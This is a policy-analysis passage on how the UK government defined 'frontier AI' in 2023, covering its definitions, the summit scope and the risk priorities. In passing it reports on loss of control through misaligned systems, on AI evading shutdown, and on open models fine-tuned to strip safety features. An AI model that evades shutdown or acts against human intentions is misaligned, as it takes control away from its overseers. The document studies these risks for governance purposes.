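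Evidence from another witness, Neil Lawrence, suggests that more than the order of the Taskforce's tasks changed. Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the AI Council, had chaired a group that gathered ideas for the Taskforce on DSIT's behalf. One idea was to work closely with the call centres that handle the public's dealings with government. "We did not have a defence idea," Lawrence told the peers, and he wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing the security work. His group had evidently been planning for the Taskforce as ministers had announced it in April.

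Ben Brooks of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, welcomed the Taskforce but wanted public investment in models "behind the frontier as well". He too understood the term as relative. He counted two to four companies developing frontier models, all based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and expected most uses in the economy to need only small models that firms could adapt and inspect themselves.

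### A second definition within three weeks

On 19 September, ministers gave Parliament their own explanation for the new name in a written statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). They said they were "explicitly acknowledging" the Taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier, and again referred to systems that could threaten public safety and global security. This is the clearest official reason on record, and it is consistent with Hogarth's.

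The rest of the statement is less precise. Ministers noted growing concern about "the advanced capabilities of frontier AI and foundation models", which treats the two as separate classes, although one contains the other under the definition of 7 September. They also said that the Taskforce would "deliver public sector use cases in Frontier AI models". The new term suited that task badly, because a school or hospital might well prefer a cheaper model that was neither dangerous nor the best in the world.

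The second definition, the relative one that the government used all autumn, came six days later in an introduction to the summit that officials wrote for participants and the public. The web version, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The publication page dates the introduction to 25 September, 18 days after the renaming. A copy of the original document, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), already has this wording, so officials did not add it when they revised the introduction in October.

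The definition of frontier AI no longer depended on danger, but officials still discussed these models because of their risks. They wrote that they had chosen which systems the summit would cover "based on the risks they may pose", and that they expected to find the most dangerous capabilities at the frontier and, in some cases, in narrow systems.

Official documents also loosened the connection between frontier models and foundation models. The definition of 7 September made every frontier model a foundation model, while the glossary of the summit introduction describes frontier models as "most often" foundation models. The glossary defines the older term separately, in the words of the Stanford group that coined it.

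Officials did not mention or explain the change to the definition. They wrote only that theirs built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors", whom they did not name. The most likely corporate source is the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding companies published a very similar definition in July. The match is not exact, unlike the earlier match with GovAI's summary.

A relative definition was probably easier to use at an international meeting, because it let British officials invite the leading companies without judging whose models might severely threaten public safety. The earlier definition would have required that judgement before anyone had agreed how to test for such a threat. This is an inference from the timing and from how officials used the definition. They said only that they would discuss their understanding of the term with attendees and that they were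 still working out where the frontier lay.

### The October papers and the summit

By October 2023, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) was using what it called "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI in a paper on future risks. It had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, so most of that work predated the definition. GO-Science added that frontier AI at that time consisted primarily of foundation models with transformer architectures, the neural network design behind systems such as GPT-4.

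DSIT adopted the same definition for the summit in its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. The paper illustrated the term with what the best systems could already do, such as write fluent text, turn ordinary instructions into working code, translate between many languages and score highly in school exams. These useful skills were already available in products, and would not have been enough to make a model "frontier" under the danger-based definition.

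The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also applied the term to companies. Its release of 27 October 2023, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, announced that "top frontier AI firms" had published their safety policies at Donelan's request. On the same day, officials set out safety processes for "frontier AI companies" to consider. None of this was law, but the government now used the term for the firms it expected to act.

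Hogarth used the term to argue for urgency. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, of 30 October 2023, he wrote that the frontier was "moving very fast". He expected that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could be another significant jump beyond the best of 2023.

The summit gave the term international standing. On 1 November the countries present agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. The Declaration places particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which it describes as highly capable general-purpose models, "including foundation models", that match or exceed the best of the day, together with relevant narrow AI that could cause harm. The governments used both terms and included some systems that the British definition of frontier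 AI left out.

In its chair's statement, the UK government described the result as "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI", a more modest claim than an agreed definition. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave the purpose as identifying the next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. One of those steps was testing, and in a separate statement the UK government recorded that governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, in line with local law.

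The next day, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the Taskforce would become AISI, with Hogarth remaining as chair. It had been called the Frontier AI Taskforce for exactly eight weeks.

The AI Safety Institute's name includes neither "frontier" nor "foundation model", and officials gave it the job of testing "emerging types of AI". Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, uses "advanced AI" when discussing the technology's effects on work, science and security. It also describes advances at the frontier as making existing harms worse.

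### How the term could have reached officials

No published document names who chose "frontier AI" for the Taskforce or who replaced the first definition. However, the government had several documented connections to the people who were already using the term.

The strongest evidence is the wording of 7 September. Somebody in or near government must have had GovAI's summary, or a text that quoted it. In July its authors, Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, had listed among their open questions how their proposals might fit into "the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce". They wrote as GovAI researchers, but acknowledged that the full paper's industry co-authors might make readers suspect bias, and called that suspicion "healthy".

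The companies had a more direct route to ministers through the May meeting and the agreement on access to their models. Anthropic had used "frontier models" in its published strategy since March, so Sunak or his advisers may well have picked up the word in these talks, but there is no public record of the words the companies used. If they did press the term on the government, they had not yet persuaded the officials who wrote the Hogarth press release six days later.

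The term may also have come from the summit team, which was writing about frontier AI before the Taskforce changed its name. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, had joined the Taskforce's advisory board in August, according to UKTN. In the September statement to Parliament, ministers said that as vice-chair he would "unite the Taskforce's work with preparations for the Summit". This would naturally have led to a shared vocabulary, although nobody has documented that Clifford proposed it.

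Hogarth announced seven board members on the day of the renaming. Two of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had co-written the May paper by Shevlane and colleagues that defined the frontier by comparison with the best existing models. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI. Some of Hogarth's new researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. "Frontier model" was probably already an ordinary expression for all of them.

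One outside partner, Collective Intelligence Project co-founder Divya Siddarth, had co-written both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the May paper. Hogarth announced on 7 September that Siddarth would join the Taskforce on secondment to help develop tests of the models' social effects. He did not mention Siddarth having any part in choosing the name.

Other links are more distant in time. Schuett advised the British government on AI regulation before joining GovAI, according to the biography in Schuett and Williams's *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800-1*, which does not describe the advice. Jade Leung, one of the six main contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, had become the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser by December 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Holding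 those posts in 2025 is not evidence that Leung influenced the name officials chose in September 2023.

The claim that the industry supplied the government's vocabulary is therefore partly right. The first definition came from a think tank's summary of a paper with many authors, some of whom worked for AI companies. The second was closer to the companies' wording. But the groups who wrote about, built and tested these models and advised ministers on them overlapped so much that the term could have reached the government by several routes at once.

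### Where officials kept "foundation models"

Other parts of government kept using the older term. The Competition and Markets Authority published its initial review of "AI Foundation Models" on 18 September, eleven days after the renaming. Ministers praised the review in their statement to Parliament the next day and used the same term.

The broader category made sense for a competition regulator. Brooks told the Lords about an open language model that rivalled GPT-3.5 and had been released the week before with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. The model was less capable than GPT-4, and so arguably not a frontier model, but a small company could build on it without paying a leading developer. A review limited to frontier models could have missed this source of competition.

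DSIT also needed the concept of foundation models. Its October discussion paper on frontier AI reproduced a diagram from the CMA's review of foundation models. This was reasonable, because the leading models were foundation models and developers built them in broadly the same way as weaker ones.

Ministers sometimes mixed the two terms. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, gave both the old and the new name of the Taskforce in a written answer of 28 September (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In a Lords debate on 4 December, he called it "the then frontier model task force", a name it had never had (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

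Camrose was clearer about the change in policy. In evidence on the UK Parliament website, he told a committee that the government had shifted its emphasis towards safety after the March white paper. He said the white paper's tone, though not its content, had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety".

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the UK government summarised the public's answers under the heading "Foundation models and the regulatory framework". However, it considered new responsibilities for developers under a heading that referred to "highly capable general-purpose AI systems", a phrase that closely follows the opening of its definition of frontier AI.

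## The government's definition, clause by clause

From late September 2023, British officials used the same definition in the summit introduction, DSIT's October discussion paper and Annex A, GO-Science's paper on future risks. Frontier AI means:

- "highly capable general-purpose AI models"
- that "can perform a wide variety of tasks"
- and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models"

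DSIT's discussion paper also named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and Bard as examples of frontier AI. It excluded three systems as too narrow: AlphaFold, AlphaGo (a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go) and DALL·E 3 (OpenAI's image generator). These examples are the best guide to what officials meant, because the definition's wording is vague.

### Ability and breadth

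"Highly capable" doesn't specify a level of ability. A model that equals the best in the world is highly capable by any ordinary standard, so the last clause makes the phrase redundant unless every existing model is poor. DSIT dropped both "highly capable" and "general-purpose" from the shorter definition in the discussion paper's glossary, presumably because it thought they added little.

The phrase also doesn't specify what a model must be capable of. GO-Science reported that GPT-4, at launch, ranked in the top 11 percent on the SAT Math test, which American students take for university entrance, but in the bottom 20 percent on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition with harder problems. An official could have cited the first result to call GPT-4 highly capable at mathematics, or the second to deny it.

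"General-purpose" and "can perform a wide variety of tasks" mean nearly the same thing, though the first may refer to what a model is for and the second to what it can do. If a hospital fine-tunes GPT-4 to summarise patients' letters, it gives the model a single purpose, but the model may keep most of its other abilities. Officials seem to have considered such cases, since they added in the glossary of the summit introduction that frontier AI "can then enable narrow use cases". A narrow use therefore does not by itself exclude a model from the definition.

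Together the two phrases exclude AlphaFold, however well it predicts protein structures. But officials did not say how many tasks make a wide variety, or how different the tasks must be. DSIT left out its three narrow systems because they "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks", a comparison with frontier models that sets no minimum.

This clause is easy to apply to AlphaGo but harder to apply to DALL·E 3. A designer can use DALL·E 3 to make a book cover, a logo or a picture of an unbuilt room, which could count as three tasks or one. GO-Science listed generating images and video among the abilities of frontier models, so making pictures counted towards being frontier AI but was not enough without other skills. In one of its five scenarios for 2030, GO-Science put "relatively narrow but capable AI systems" at the frontier, although the definition excludes them.

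The word "can" sets a low standard of reliability. On a generous reading, a model can write programs even if only one in ten of them works. DSIT listed a dozen things that frontier AI could do, from writing code to explaining jokes, but noted that it did them "with varying degrees of success and reliability".

### "Match or exceed"

The Frontier Model Forum's July definition, as Google published it, covered only models that "exceed" the best existing ones. British officials added "match", which brought in the leading models already on the market and any others as capable. The broader definition suited a summit whose guests already had products in use.

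The same word separates the government's definition from the danger-based one in *Frontier AI Regulation*. That paper expressed the view in July that no model then in use had severely dangerous capabilities. Three months later DSIT named existing models as frontier AI without claiming that they were that dangerous, and no change in GPT-4 explains the difference.

Some readers still took the term to refer mainly to future models. The day before the summit, the law firm Bristows explained the government's definition to clients in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023). The piece identifies GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as the most advanced models of the day, and concludes that the debate was about their successors and others of equivalent scale. That reading fits the definition's "exceed" better than its "match", and is closer to the July paper, which Bristows also discussed, than to DSIT's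 examples.

Officials did not explain how to compare models with different strengths. On the strictest reading, a model has to match every capability of every leading model, which none did in October 2023. GO-Science reported that Claude could take in a prompt of about 75,000 words and GPT-4 about 24,000. GPT-4 could answer questions about pictures, while Claude worked only with text. On the loosest reading, a model has to match the leaders in just one respect, so a good translation model with a few other skills might qualify. Officials probably meant something like overall ability, but they did not say how to measure it.

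The definition also doesn't say how close a model must come to count as a match. DSIT gave "the models behind ChatGPT" as an example, which seems to include both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since ChatGPT ran on both. Yet elsewhere in the discussion paper, DSIT described the advance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as substantial. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 scored below most humans and GPT-4 scored around the human median. If GPT-3.5 was close enough to count, so were other models of similar strength, including the open model from Abu Dhabi that Ben Brooks had described to the House of Lords. If it wasn't, DSIT's example was too broad.

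GO-Science had similar trouble with Meta. It listed the company with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a likely developer of frontier models in the near future, and cited Llama 2, Meta's latest language model, as a sign of its progress. Llama 2 was an open-weight model, meaning people could download its trained parameters and run it themselves. But most of the experts GO-Science consulted did not expect open models to catch up with the leading laboratories, so Llama 2 was probably behind the frontier.

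The Frontier Model Forum later filled some of these gaps in its own definition. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for the purposes of membership, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged by a range of ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk capabilities. A model therefore stays in the class until a better one has been in wide use for a year, and a company a few months behind the leader can also qualify. The Forum intended this, to include more organisations that could contribute to its work. The British definition has neither the waiting period nor the tests.

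### When is "today"?

The most troublesome word in the definition is "today's". It could mean the day somebody applies the definition, in which case the standard rises as models improve, or the day officials wrote it, in which case the standard stays where the best models were in autumn 2023.

In GO-Science's scenarios for 2030, frontier AI means "the most capable and general models available in 2030", so the date of comparison moves forward with time. Most people also use the word "frontier" this way, and this usage keeps the class small.

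The wording gives some support to the fixed date. With a moving date, "exceed" is almost redundant, because a model that surpasses the most advanced ones immediately becomes the most advanced. The word could only describe models still in development, or the moment of release. With a fixed date, "match" describes the best models of 2023 and "exceed" describes better ones that come later. Officials never stated which date they meant, and in October 2023 they didn't need to, since both readings then covered the same models.

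The readings soon gave different results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that in late 2023 the most advanced models completed fewer than 5 percent of the institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, the most advanced models completed more than 40 percent. Under the reading with a moving date, GPT-4 had clearly left the class by then, although it could still do everything it had done when DSIT included it.

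If the definition is tied to a fixed date, GPT-4 still counts as frontier AI, but so do many other models. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from that June, on hacking tasks. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, which were far ahead of anything from 2023. Open-weight models can also be very cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

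The table applies both readings to five models, taking "match" to mean roughly equal overall ability.

| Model | If "today" is December 2026 | If "today" is October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Out, because newer models have overtaken it | In |
| Llama 2 (2023, open-weight) | Out | Out, unless "match" allows a wide margin |
| AlphaFold | Out, because it is narrow | Out, because it is narrow |
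| DALL·E 3 | Out, if making images is one kind of task | Out, for the same reason |
| GLM-5.2 (2026, open-weight) | Out, unless "match" allows a lag of several months | In |

AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 fail on breadth whatever the date, but the date decides whether GPT-4 and GLM-5.2 qualify. If the date moves, GLM-5.2 was probably outside the class even on the day of its release, because that April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. Those two would have qualified in April on either reading. Under the Forum's 12-month rule, GLM-5.2 would probably also have counted, at least if its results in other fields were as good as in hacking.

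Neither reading serves all of the government's aims. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's list of precautions that companies might take, is meant for "a very small number of AI organisations at the cutting edge". It defines a frontier AI organisation as one that develops frontier AI. With a fixed date, the list would gradually come to cover dozens of companies, some of them small. A moving date keeps the number down but excludes a model as soon as it is no longer among the best, even if people have only just discovered what it can do.

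### What officials could measure

An official who wanted to apply "match" in October 2023 would have looked for a test, and there wasn't an agreed one. GO-Science instead described the abilities of frontier models under ten headings:

- content creation
- computer vision
- planning and reasoning
- theory of mind, or working out what other people believe and feel
- memory
- mathematics
- predicting the physical world
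- robotics
- autonomous agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without help
- trustworthiness

The descriptions are more sceptical than the phrase "highly capable" suggests. Language models could write fluently and beat the average person in some exams, but they regularly stated falsehoods, because their training rewarded likely sequences of words and did not teach them to check facts. They could pass law and business exams yet fail at simple problems. Their planning got worse when researchers gave the key items in a problem random names, which may mean they were matching patterns from their training data. They did not learn from conversations with users and sometimes overlooked information in the middle of a long prompt. An unverified blog reported that AutoGPT, a program that made GPT-4 act as an agent, had built an app by itself, but other users found that it often got stuck asking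 and answering its own questions.

GO-Science also acknowledged that the evidence was weak. Developers had carried out the most extensive evaluations, with little peer review. Some test questions might have been in the training data, which would inflate the scores. Rewording a prompt could change a result. There were no universally agreed measures for the characteristics that experts considered most dangerous, such as the ability to evade shutdown. These problems make "match" hard to apply, because two honest evaluators could rank the same pair of models differently.

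Better tests have not entirely removed the problem. The institute's 2025 report compared open and closed models using two outside sources. Open models were about four months behind on an index of general benchmarks from the firm Artificial Analysis, and about eight months behind on a measure from the research group METR, which is based on the length of tasks a model can complete. An official would have to choose between the tests before deciding whether an open model had matched the leaders.

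The phrase "capabilities present in" the leading models poses a further difficulty, because a capability can be present before anyone finds it. DSIT warned that researchers and users often discovered abilities that developers' tests had missed. The standard that other models have to match is therefore partly unknown. Even less is known about it if "today's most advanced models" include ones that companies have built but not released. GO-Science pointed out that outsiders had trouble monitoring models still in development.

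GO-Science also contradicted the definition when it wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy, autonomy and understanding of the physical world, and some ability to improve themselves, to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". The best models of the day met the definition automatically, because it used them as the standard. GO-Science seems to have treated frontier AI as a level of generality that no system had reached, which is closer to artificial general intelligence. The lapse is small, but it shows how easily even the government's own specialists could read a fixed standard into the term.

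### Fine-tuning, tools and products

The definition covers models, but people use models inside larger systems. A common addition is a scaffold, a program that prompts a model to make a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. DSIT said in the discussion paper that scaffolds, better prompts and fine-tuning could all improve a model at little cost, so many people could make these improvements. DSIT did not say whether officials should compare models before or after them.

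Scaffolding can change which AI system ranks as most capable. The AI Security Institute compared models given only a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built from them. In late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate on a set of software engineering problems by almost 40 percent. For much of the period studied, even the newest model with a minimal scaffold did worse than the best agent built on the previous generation, though the gap had narrowed in the most recent tests. A company could therefore have used an older model to build a system that outperformed the frontier model on its own, but the definition, read literally, excludes that system.

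The government's definition has no equivalent of the rule that Anderljung's group made for models that somebody could fine-tune into a threat. In *Emerging processes*, officials did suggest that companies could repeat their risk assessments after fine-tuning a model or giving it tools or plug-ins. But they addressed this advice to organisations that develop frontier AI, and did not explain whether these included a start-up that downloads a leading model and retrains it.

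The focus on models also leaves out most of the firms that sell AI. DSIT noted that a few well-funded organisations built the best models, while many smaller ones built products on top of them. A product can become more useful or more dangerous when its maker adds a search tool or removes a filter, even if the model stays the same. Wiggin's *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, confuses products with models when it lists ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of the most advanced models. DSIT had referred to the models underlying them.

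The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers one way to close this gap by counting agents, groups of cooperating agents and robots as frontier AI if developers build them on leading models. This definition better describes what people were using by 2026, but it makes systems even harder to classify. Whether a system qualifies depends partly on its tools and permissions, so a change in permissions could change its classification.

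### Why officials left the wording loose

Officials gave several reasons for not defining the term more exactly. DSIT wrote that AI was hard to define because it was evolving quickly, and offered its definition only "for the purposes of the Summit". It did not want to tie the term to language models, because frontier systems might one day use a different technology. In the summit introduction, officials added that they could not know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be.

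The government also acknowledged that the UK was still working to establish where "the frontier of AI development currently is" and how it might move, so its definition described something it had not yet located.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists several elements that a legal definition could use, including technical inputs, measures of capability and how a model is deployed. Officials chose capability but did not specify how to measure it. That was reasonable at the time. The discussion paper and Annex A both carried notices that they were not government policy, and no company faced a penalty based on whether its models met the definition. A more exact definition might have been out of date within months.

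*Emerging processes* suggested that developers set risk thresholds specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed them. The government's own definition of frontier AI would not meet that standard. Officials admitted that the science of evaluation was too young for tests chosen in advance to detect every risk reliably, which also excuses the imprecision of their definition.

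The job of deciding which models were at the frontier passed in practice to the AI Security Institute, which did this by choosing models to test. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems. For its trends report, it selected language models that it judged to represent the frontier and to be most likely to end up in high-stakes uses. The report's glossary has no entry for "frontier AI". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) uses "frontier AI systems", "leading AI models" and "the most advanced AI systems" interchangeably.

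The institute's 2026 study of hacking described Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as a "sub-cyber-frontier model", meaning that it was behind the leading models at hacking. This implies a separate frontier for each kind of ability, so a model could be at the frontier for hacking but not for biology. The 2023 definition does not allow for this because it makes only a single comparison.

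## Which systems and risks the framing included and left out

British officials extended the summit's scope beyond frontier AI to some narrow systems, but gave priority to only two of the many kinds of harm that AI might cause. The summit could therefore cover a system but not the harm it caused, or vice versa.

### The scope diagram

Officials set out the scope in a diagram, which they put in the September introduction and again in the October discussion paper. They sorted AI by how general it was and how much risk it posed. DSIT also listed the four resulting groups in words:

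| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk systems |
| General-purpose AI | Frontier AI, such as cutting-edge LLMs | Sub-frontier foundation models |

Officials used a different test for each row of the diagram. They included a narrow system if it was dangerous, but a general-purpose model only if it was among the most capable. They left out a simple chess program because it was harmless, and presumably left out Llama 2 because GPT-4 was better, regardless of the harm people could do with Llama 2. The diagram has no box for a dangerous foundation model that is no longer among the most capable.

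The UK government said in the introduction that a small set of harms were "most likely to be realised at the frontier", or in a few cases through very specific narrow systems. This plausibly predicts where new dangers first appear, but it holds only until other developers match the capabilities of last year's leading system.

Officials said they included narrow AI partly because general systems might use narrow ones as tools. For example, an LLM could operate a protein-design program for someone who didn't know how to.

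The paper was less clear about what narrow AI was. The glossary defined it as AI designed for a specific task. The main text said that the summit should also consider the risks of the technology "in use cases", and that these were sometimes called narrow AI systems. This confuses how a system is used with what kind of system it is. A recruitment agency that asks GPT-4 to rank CVs is using a general model for a narrow purpose.

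The diagram includes dangerous narrow AI, but in the discussion paper that reprints it, DSIT left out AlphaFold, AlphaGo and DALL·E 3 as too narrow. Those omissions would fit the diagram if none of the three were dangerous, and AlphaGo plainly isn't. But excluding systems for being narrow would also exclude a model for bioengineering, which could be dangerous.

DSIT did not keep strictly to this exclusion. When it discussed biological weapons, it mentioned AlphaFold2 and RFDiffusion, a program for designing proteins, as narrower tools that people could combine with frontier AI, which could give them instructions and make them easier to use. The paper therefore covered narrow AI mainly as something to be used with LLMs. Narrow AI was one of the two groups in the summit's scope, but the long paper given to guests had only a few sentences on it.

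### Misuse and loss of control first

Officials defined AI safety broadly in the introduction, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The harms could be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological or economic, and they could affect anyone from one person to the whole world. For the summit, however, officials picked out two categories:

- misuse, as when AI helps somebody carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, or interfere with a critical system
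- loss of control, which might come from advanced systems that do not act in line with human values and intentions

The paper left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to others. It said AI could cause these harms "both at the frontier and not", so they were set aside even for the most advanced models. For example, the risk of GPT-4 helping a terrorist was in scope, but the risk of it treating job applicants unfairly was out of scope, or at least not a priority.

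The introduction lists where the other risks were to be addressed. The international forums were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation) and the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks among the G7 countries. The domestic efforts were the work DSIT had announced in its March white paper and "wider work across government". Officials wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative".

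The government also limited the summit's scope because it would last two days and have about 100 participants. To hear from more people, it held events beforehand with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society. The British Academy's event was about AI for the public good, and the Turing Institute's was about British strengths in AI safety. The public could also put questions to Matt Clifford on X and to Michelle Donelan on LinkedIn.

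Two think tanks later described the scope similarly. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called the government's choice precise and noted that officials had justified it by pointing to the G7's talks and other existing dialogues. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* said the focus on extreme risks complemented work on a much wider set of social issues at the United Nations, the OECD, the G20 and elsewhere. Neither shows that those other bodies were dealing with the risks effectively.

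By late October, the government had relaxed the division. In *Emerging processes*, published on 27 October, the UK government listed "misuse, loss of control and societal harms" as the risks the summit would address. DSIT's discussion paper has a long passage on societal harms, which comes before the passages on misuse and loss of control. It covers three subjects:

- **The information environment.** DSIT cited an Ofcom study in which 30 percent of British adults who go online were unsure whether information was true or did not consider the question. It warned that chatbots might suggest toxic substances as medicine or expose children to unsuitable material.
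- **Jobs.** DSIT considered information technology, finance and law the most exposed sectors, and said that new jobs might roughly offset the losses.
- **Bias.** Models can absorb stereotypes from their training data and magnify them, which matters most in recruitment, lending and healthcare.

No official document explains the change. Criticism of the introduction may have contributed. Or DSIT's discussion paper may have included the most familiar risks because it could not describe the risks of these models without them. GO-Science's paper, an annex to DSIT's, kept closer to the original plan. It said that mitigating present risks such as disinformation was of "very substantial" importance, but left them to other publications.

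The categories also overlapped. DSIT treated false information as a societal harm when people spread it by accident and as misuse when they spread it on purpose, although the text might be the same. It wrote that discrimination by a model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the developers did not intend it. Alignment problems were one of the causes of loss of control, which was a priority. DSIT's examples of people handing over decisions to misaligned systems were algorithms that recommend extremist content and medical software that misdiagnoses patients. Many such programs are narrow and far from the frontier.

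The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the summit, covered a wider list of risks than the introduction. It gave prominence to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control at the frontier, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also stated that frontier AI might amplify disinformation, and that it was urgent to deal with fairness, bias, privacy and other issues that arise from AI in general.

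| Risk | Summit introduction (September) | Discussion paper (October) | Bletchley Declaration (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks and cyberattacks | Priority | Covered | Special concern |
| Loss of control | Priority | Covered, as a disputed risk | Included |
| Disinformation | Left to other bodies | Covered twice, as societal harm and as misuse | Included, as something frontier AI may amplify |
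| Bias and discrimination | Left to other bodies | Covered | Included among the wider issues |
| Job losses | Left to other bodies | Covered | Not listed as a risk |

By November, the framing therefore covered a fairly wide range of risks, but it was still narrow in the systems it covered. Neither the October papers nor the Declaration brought foundation models below the frontier back in.

### Four test cases

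The government defended the narrow scope by arguing that other rules and institutions would deal with the systems and risks it left out. That argument holds better in some cases than in others.

A program that ranks job applicants may mark down women because its developer trained it on a company's past hiring decisions. Such a program was out of scope because it is narrow and cannot cause a catastrophe. If the developer had built it on GPT-4, that model would have been in scope, but bias was not one of the two priorities. DSIT did explain in the discussion paper why bias is difficult to prevent. Removing race and gender from the data generally does not work, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details. A rejected applicant who suspects bias may have no way to confirm it.

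The government's argument best fits the case of biased recruitment software, which British law already covered. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in recruitment whether a manager or a program makes the choice, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce it. The Information Commissioner's Office can investigate what the employer does with applicants' personal data. The bias was hard to find and prove, but a summit on frontier AI would have done little to change that.

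It is harder to say whether the framing covered image generators that people use to make deepfakes. DSIT called DALL·E 3 a narrow system, while the Ada Lovelace Institute counts image generators such as Midjourney among the tools built on foundation models. An ordinary image generator was therefore either a sub-frontier foundation model, which was out of scope, or a narrow system, which was in scope only if it had dangerous capabilities. Officials did not define these, but their example was bioengineering, so they probably did not have fake photographs in mind. The Institute also notes that one of the methods behind deepfakes has been in use since 2014, so a tool does not need to match the best models to make them.

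Government papers and legislation partly covered the harms from deepfakes. The introduction left misinformation, such as a fake video of a politician, to other bodies, though DSIT discussed deepfakes under misuse in October. DSIT also mentioned sextortion scams as a possible harm from AI-assisted crime. The Online Safety Act 2023, which became law a week before the summit, addressed sexual deepfakes. It made sharing an intimate image of somebody without consent, whether real or fake, an offence in England and Wales, and gave Ofcom, the communications regulator, powers over the platforms where such images circulate. Parliament did not legislate against making a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it until 2025. These laws mainly apply to the people who make or share images and the sites that host them, and put far less responsibility on whoever released the image generator.

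The third case is an open-weight model, well behind the leading ones, that a criminal fine-tunes to write convincing scam emails or malicious software. The summit treated misuse in cyberattacks as a priority, but this model was out of scope. DSIT pointed out that once a developer has released a model openly, anyone can keep a copy permanently, and that fine-tuning it to add abilities or remove safety features is relatively cheap. People can also run the model privately, which DSIT thought "would likely remain undetected". It gave the example of Alpaca, an open model that researchers had trained on GPT-3.5's answers and that lacked GPT-3.5's safety features.

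Other British laws applied to people who used a model to commit crimes. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits hacking and making tools for it, and fraud law covers scams. But the police have to find the offender first, usually after the damage is done. Nobody had the job of judging whether a model was safe to release because, as DSIT had acknowledged in March, LLMs did not fall squarely within any regulator's remit. The introduction did not give anyone that job either. It named other places to handle the risks the summit left out but none for the models it excluded, so the claim that the summit complemented other work is weakest for those models.

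The danger-based definition that officials used on 7 September might have worked better here, though it probably still wouldn't have included a model that wrote scams. It would have included a model that could help with a serious attack on a power grid, even if several better models existed.

The last case, a biological design tool, was in scope for both its type of system and its risk. The diagram gave models for bioengineering as its example of dangerous narrow AI, and the introduction gave biological attacks as its first example of misuse. DSIT wrote that such tools could already produce new proteins with single, simple functions and help people engineer organisms with combinations of desired properties. It also noted that developers often release these tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

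DSIT reported that experts disagreed about how serious the danger was, that the effect of current systems was still limited, and that laboratory work on anything new remained difficult. Studies had not yet established whether an LLM helped a would-be attacker more than a web search did. Existing British rules focused on the laboratory stage. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans making biological weapons, and other laws control who may hold dangerous pathogens. In voluntary guidance added in October 2024, DSIT asked companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. These measures could stop an attacker whatever design tool they had used, open or closed, but none required the tool's developer to test it.

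The framing fully covered one of the four cases. Of the other three, the hiring tool was reasonably well covered elsewhere, and the deepfake generator was partly covered. The fine-tuned model was the main gap, and the only one of the three that involved a risk the government had called urgent.

### Criticism of the category

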